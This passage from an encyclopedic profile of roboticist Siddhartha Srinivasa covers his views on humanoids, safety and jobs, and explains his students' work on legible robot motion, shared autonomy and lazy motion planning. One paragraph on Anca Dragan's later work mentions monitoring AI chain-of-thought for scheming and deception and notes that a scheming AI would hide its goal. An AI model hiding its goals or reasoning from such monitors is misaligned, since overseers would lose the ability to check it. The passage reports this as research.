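Srinivasa's main criticism of his field is that it has a "last-mile problem". He told GeekWire in 2025 that robots can now fold laundry or clear a table in demonstrations, but that people won't pay for those tasks. He said he hadn't seen "any great success in robotics" beyond fulfillment. If he meant all robots, he overlooked the vacuum cleaners and surgical robots that companies have sold for years. The claim is easier to defend for robots that handle varied objects without a person steering them. Berkshire Grey, which he counts as a success, got its machines into customers' warehouses, but its fall in value shows that a company with working robots can still struggle as a business.

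He has made the technical side of this argument since his Amazon years. He said a video needs only one successful backflip, while the real work lies in the failed attempts. He said the most satisfying part of robotics was taking a system from 80% to 95 or 96%. That gain matters for household jobs because they have many steps. If a job has ten steps and each must succeed, a robot that manages 80% of steps finishes the job about one time in nine. At 96%, it finishes about two times in three, which still wouldn't satisfy most buyers. By this measure, his lab's feeding robot, which succeeds in 75% of pick-ups, is at an earlier stage than Amazon's arms.

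He has become more critical of humanoid robots. In 2025 he said he wasn't sure that the human shape was the right one, and that a useful robot might have three arms or seven fingers. According to Cobot's summary of a later interview, he called humanoids the wrong default and people "a local minimum in evolution". A local minimum is a solution that no small change would improve, like the paths on which CHOMP sometimes gets stuck. Pod Engine's *Running AI Agents at Amazon Scale* (2026) dates the episode to June 30, 2026. Cobot, which hosted the interview, sells a wheeled robot that doesn't look like a person, so his view suited the company.

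Srinivasa proposes changing the task or the place to suit robots. This is his answer to the usual case for humanoids, which is that people built homes and workplaces for the human body. In the Madrona podcast he suggested that a central plant could collect, wash and return everyone's laundry, which would be easier than putting a laundry robot in every home. Farmers could likewise grow strawberries that are easy for robots to pick. This approach works for businesses that can redesign their whole process, but it does less for someone who needs help in an existing kitchen.

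Price may also favour humanoids. Srinivasa says a humanoid that used to cost a couple of million dollars now costs $15,000 to $20,000. If manufacturers make them in large numbers, a humanoid could be the cheapest robot for a job even if another shape would do it better.

Other experts disagree more about timing. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying in March 2025 that the problem was "a few" years from a solution. Six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Srinivasa's forecast for general-purpose robots, whatever their shape, was closer to Brooks's.

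### Safety and self-driving

Srinivasa calls safety "a must-have" and assumes that robots will fail. In the Madrona podcast he said that designers should study a robot's failures and ignore its best videos. He joked that an alien who knew children only from YouTube would think they were all virtuoso pianists. A robot must first detect that something has gone wrong, which is hard because it often doesn't register that it has missed an object. Designers then need to plan a safe way out of each kind of failure. He also wants people to label the robot's data so that the robot can learn from their judgment.

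The Cruise accident, which happened after that podcast, fits his description. The car's software wrongly registered the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, which was the standard response to that kind of collision.

He also favours arms that sense force and give way on contact, and calls them "intrinsically safe". That is too strong, because such an arm can still hurt someone if it is holding a fork near their face. This is why ADA also needs its force limit.

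In 2025 Srinivasa told GeekWire that robots must learn new tasks quickly while they work, as he did when he learned to stain a fence within the first fifth of the job. He said they must also do this safely. These aims conflict because a robot that changes its behaviour on the job may act in ways its makers never tested. Amazon's system largely avoided the conflict by retraining models centrally and trying them on a few robots first, which is slower than learning on the job.

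Srinivasa uses "safety" to mean that a robot should not injure people or damage things. In his interviews with GeekWire, Madrona and Amazon Science, he does not discuss AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risks from AI or regulation.

Srinivasa had expected self-driving to arrive before general-purpose robots. In 2025 he said that self-driving was "close, but not there yet" and that general-purpose robotics was "certainly five years behind". That spring Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving about 250,000 paid driverless rides a week across several American cities. But in May it recalled its driving software because cars had run into gates and chains. "Close" was therefore a fair description, since the service was running but unusual obstacles still caused failures, much as unfamiliar packages do in a warehouse. His five-year gap is harder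 to check because he didn't say what would count as achieving either goal. If self-driving counted as solved today, his estimate would put general-purpose robots in 2031 or later.

### Jobs

Srinivasa rejects the common reassurance that robots will create more jobs than they destroy, as the Industrial Revolution did. He called this "the lazy argument" in his 2025 interview with GeekWire. Even if the total rises, he said, the new jobs don't go to the people who lost theirs, and Pittsburgh's steelworkers did not become tech workers. He concluded that retraining is "a societal imperative". He was blunter than Amazon's robotics leaders had been in 2022, when Brady spoke of robots freeing employees for "higher-level tasks".

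Evidence from Amazon supports his worry but complicates his remedy. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of the company's operations. The team expected that Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

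Those figures refer to jobs that Amazon would never fill. Warehouse workers change jobs often, so a company can cut its workforce over time without dismissing anyone, and a retraining programme for dismissed workers would miss most of the people affected. Someone who would have taken a warehouse job in 2027 has no employer to retrain them, so Srinivasa's argument would have to extend to public training. He has not said who should pay for it. In the same interview he told founders that 50 to 60% of fulfillment work was still open to automation and that there was "a lot of juice left to squeeze".

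## Students, their joint research with him, and honors

Srinivasa has done most of his research with students. HERB's handovers of objects had shown how important it is for a person and a robot to know what the other is about to do, and two doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon worked on this problem. Anca Dragan, who graduated in 2015, studied how a robot can make its goal clear to a person. Shervin Javdani, who graduated in 2017, studied how a robot can help a person when it has to guess the person's goal.

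### Legible and predictable motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued that predictability and legibility are different properties and can conflict, whereas many roboticists had assumed that a robot's goal would be clear if it moved as people expect. Predictable motion matches what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect, while legible motion reveals the goal to a watcher who doesn't know it. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table together, and the robot reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. The person needs to know early which bottle the robot is reaching for, so as to take the other. If the robot's hand goes straight for the bottle, its motion is predictable, but for much of the way it could almost as well be going for the left one. Swinging the hand out to the right is less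 expected but makes the goal clearer.

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of the watcher. Dragan and her colleagues took theirs from psychology, where experiments suggest that people, even infants, expect others to pursue goals efficiently. In the model, efficiency is a cost C, for example the length of the path. For each possible goal G, the watcher adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish it, then compares the total with the cost of the best direct path. The more the total exceeds the direct cost, the less probable the goal:

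P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

S is the start and Q is the robot's current position. C(S→Q) is the cost so far, V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point, and P(G) is how likely the watcher thought G was before seeing the robot move. The expression in square brackets is the size of the robot's detour if G is its goal.

In an example with invented numbers, paths are scored by length, both goals are 2.0 from the start, and the watcher at first thinks them equally likely. Halfway along a straight path, the robot has travelled 1.0, with 1.0 remaining to the true goal and 1.4 to the other. The detour is 0 for the true goal and 0.4 for the other, which gives weights of 1 and 0.67, so the watcher puts the probability of the true goal at 1/1.67, or about 0.60. If the robot instead bends its path away from the other goal, it might have travelled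 1.1 by the halfway point, with 1.1 remaining to the true goal and 1.83 to the other. The detours are now 0.2 and 0.93, which raises the probability of the true goal to about 0.67 but makes the whole path 10% longer.

The legibility score of a whole path averages this probability over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and the weight f(t) can be the time left, so that early moments count more. The planner starts from the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that raise the score, much as CHOMP changes a path to lower its cost. Exaggeration, a standard technique of animators, came out of this calculation without anyone programming it. Exaggeration doesn't always help. If three objects stand in a row and the robot's goal is the middle one, bending the path either way would suggest a neighbour, so the direct path is also the most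 legible.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full results of the experiments. The team recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot on a screen, HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. They cropped out the human's head so that the eyes could not reveal the target. The dot, HERB and the human each had a direct path and an exaggerated one.

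One group of participants knew the goal and drew the path they expected. They then rated how well each video matched it on a seven-point scale, and the direct paths scored an average of 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated ones. The other participants each watched one video and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero for a wrong answer and more for a right answer the earlier they gave it. The exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

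Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in the answers. HERB was an exception, because people found its exaggerated path at least as expected as the direct one. The team asked five more people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a serious problem for the method, because the whole calculation depends on a cost function that the watcher is assumed to have in mind, and people evidently have different ideas of how an efficient robot moves.

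### A limit on exaggeration

The example also shows a flaw in the model. The distance already travelled counts equally against both goals, so the watcher compares only the remaining distances. If the robot travelled 2.0 outward and then 2.0 back to the goal, twice the necessary distance, the halfway figure would rise to about 0.75. A real person would probably wonder whether the robot was broken. The model can't represent that suspicion because it always divides all the probability among the known goals.

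In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling β on the cost of the path. They called the permitted range a "trust region" because they trusted the model only within it. To test the idea, they showed 297 people videos of the dot with seven different ceilings. Legibility rose until the ceiling reached 40, then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly at the highest ceiling, 320, although they had expected it to. People who watched that video mostly answered almost at once or waited until the end, so the score didn't capture any confusion in between.

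They then showed 90 other people only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the path with the ceiling of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the one with 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. (The 2014 paper reports both this difference in confidence and the human's predictability as significant, but gives p-values of 0.45 and 0.28, which are probably misprints for 0.045 and 0.028.) The results support having some ceiling, but they come from people watching a dot on a screen. Dragan and Srinivasa left open how a robot should choose the ceiling in a given situation.

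Dragan then tested the idea with people who worked physically alongside a robot. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), she reports that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and increased people's trust and comfort. She also applied the mathematics to gestures and to deception. Other groups used it for drones and for robots that ask for help in ordinary language.

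### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot arm can greatly help a person steering it with a joystick if it correctly infers the person's goal. A typical joystick controls two directions of movement at a time, while the arm has six, so the user must keep switching modes, such as from moving the hand to turning it. Earlier systems, including one by Dragan and Srinivasa, first predicted the user's goal and then combined their own movements with the user's. With several bites of food on a plate, such a system may not be able to predict with confidence which one the user wants until the fork has almost reached it.

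Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot help while it was still unsure. For each goal g, the robot estimates the cost Q_g(a) of finishing the task after taking action a. It then chooses the action with the lowest average cost, weighted by the probability of each goal:

Q(a) = Σ p(g) Q_g(a)

Suppose that two bites are equally likely and that turning the fork to point down saves ten seconds whichever the user wants. The expected saving is ten seconds, so the robot turns the fork. Moving towards the left-hand bite might save one second if the user wants that bite and waste one second otherwise. At even odds the expected saving is zero, so the robot leaves that movement to the user. Once the left-hand bite is 80% likely, the expected saving is 0.6 seconds, so the robot starts to help.

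The robot estimates the probabilities from the joystick input with nearly the same model that Dragan used for her watchers. It ignores its own movements, because counting them as evidence would reinforce its existing estimate. The formula is a shortcut that assumes the robot will learn the true goal at the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and his colleagues accepted this because the user's steering keeps supplying information and because the shortcut lets the robot recalculate 50 times a second.

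Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared the method with systems that predict a single goal first. They ran three experiments:

| Task | People recruited | Performance of Javdani's method | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by joystick | 10 | Faster, with less joystick movement | Leaned towards the older method, but not significantly |
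| Spearing food with a fork by joystick | 23 | Faster, with more successes and less joystick movement | Javdani's method |
| Wrapping gifts alongside HERB | 28 | No collisions, but about 5 seconds slower overall | No significant difference |

The fork experiment is the best evidence for Javdani's method. People using it had the fork in place after 18.5 seconds, while the older system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it needed to start helping. By then, users had already done the tedious part, turning the fork downward.

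People did not always want as much help as possible. A fully automatic version was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". In the grasping test, one user got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". On average, participants in the fork test ranked unaided joystick control above both full automation and the older system, though the differences were not significant.

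The method also worked badly when the camera misjudged where a bite was, because the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. All the participants in the fork test were able-bodied, so the result is weaker evidence about the people who need such an arm. Jonathan Ko's later week with ADA, when he often had to steer the last stretch himself, suggests that being able to correct the robot is as important to them as speed.

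In the gift-wrapping test, HERB stamped boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The team counted it as a collision when HERB's hand was within 8 centimetres of the person's. This happened 0.4% of the time with the older system and never with Javdani's method. People gave lower ratings when they had seen a collision, whichever method HERB was using.

Javdani assumed that users keep the same goal whatever the robot does. Stefanos Nikolaidis, another of Srinivasa's doctoral students, dropped that assumption and had the robot estimate how willing each user was to change goals in response to its help. His model is more realistic, but the computation becomes intractable when positions and movements vary continuously, as they do for a real robot arm.

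### Where the students went

Dragan became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and later moved into AI safety. The AI safety organization FAR.AI, in its profile *Anca Dragan*, lists her as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and as an associate professor at Berkeley. In July 2025 she co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the "new and fragile" chance to monitor the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, she and Rohin Shah argue that people can check such reasoning for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to keep it readable.

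As in her thesis, a person has to work out what a machine is trying to do. But HERB was meant to make its goal clear, whereas an AI system that schemes would have a reason to hide its goal. Srinivasa is not an author of either piece, and neither is evidence of his views.

His page at the University of Washington puts the number of the lab's alumni at more than 100. The Personal Robotics Lab gives these posts for some of the others:

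| Name | Time in the lab | Post on the lab's list |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Berenson | PhD 2011 | Associate professor, University of Michigan |
| Mehmet Dogar | PhD 2013 | Assistant professor, University of Leeds |
| Stefanos Nikolaidis | PhD 2018 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California |
| Gilwoo Lee | PhD 2020 | Founder and chief executive, Zordi |
| William Agnew | PhD 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher, Carnegie Mellon |
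| Liyiming Ke | PhD 2024 | Physical Intelligence, a robotics company |
| Henny Admoni | Postdoc 2015–2017 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee | Postdoc 2017–2021 | Assistant professor, Cornell University |

The list is partly out of date. It still lists Dragan as an assistant professor and places another graduate at Cruise, which has since lost its funding. Some of the other academics in the table have probably been promoted. The list also includes a Daniel Dewey among former undergraduate interns, but gives no indication of whether he is the AI safety researcher of that name.

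Even so, it gives a fair idea of where people went after the lab. Of the 23 people with doctorates, nine took jobs at companies that make driverless vehicles, among them Javdani at Aurora Innovation, and only four became professors. The move to driverless cars is understandable, since they also need to plan motion around people and for years attracted far more investment than household robots. Jennifer King, who graduated in 2016, went to Srinivasa's former company, Berkshire Grey. Postdoctoral researchers more often stayed in universities, and six of the ten became assistant professors.

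### Awards and lazy motion planning

In 2018 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Srinivasa a Fellow "for contributions to robotic manipulation and human-robot interaction". The citation appears in *Siddhartha S. Srinivasa*, a bibliography of at least 274 papers he published between 2001 and 2024. His other honors include his Boeing chair in Seattle and a demonstration award that ADA won in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He ran the 2017 Robotics: Science and Systems conference and helped write a roadmap for American robotics that its authors presented to Congress in 2013.

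His work on lazy motion planning won best-paper awards in 2018 and 2019 at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. Many planners represent a robot arm's possible motions as a network of positions joined by short movements. A computer can quickly find the shortest route through the network. Checking the movements for collisions takes much longer, because the planner must compare the whole arm's shape with every nearby object at many points along each movement.

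A lazy planner delays checking whether movements are blocked. It first assumes that every movement is clear, finds the shortest route and checks only the movements on that route. If one is blocked, the planner deletes that movement from the network and looks for the next shortest route. It stops at the first route that passes every check.

Suppose a network has 1,000 movements and each takes 10 milliseconds to check. Checking them all would take 10 seconds. If the lazy planner tries six routes of ten movements each, it makes at most 60 checks, which take at most 0.6 seconds. The first clear route it finds is still the shortest clear route in the network, since deleting a blocked movement can't create a shorter one.

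The saving is smaller when obstacles block most of the promising routes, because the planner has to search again after each failure. In a very large network, searching can take much of the time. One of Srinivasa's papers at the 2019 conference, *Generalized Lazy Search for Robot Motion Planning*, deals with this trade-off by having the planner alternate between searching and checking.
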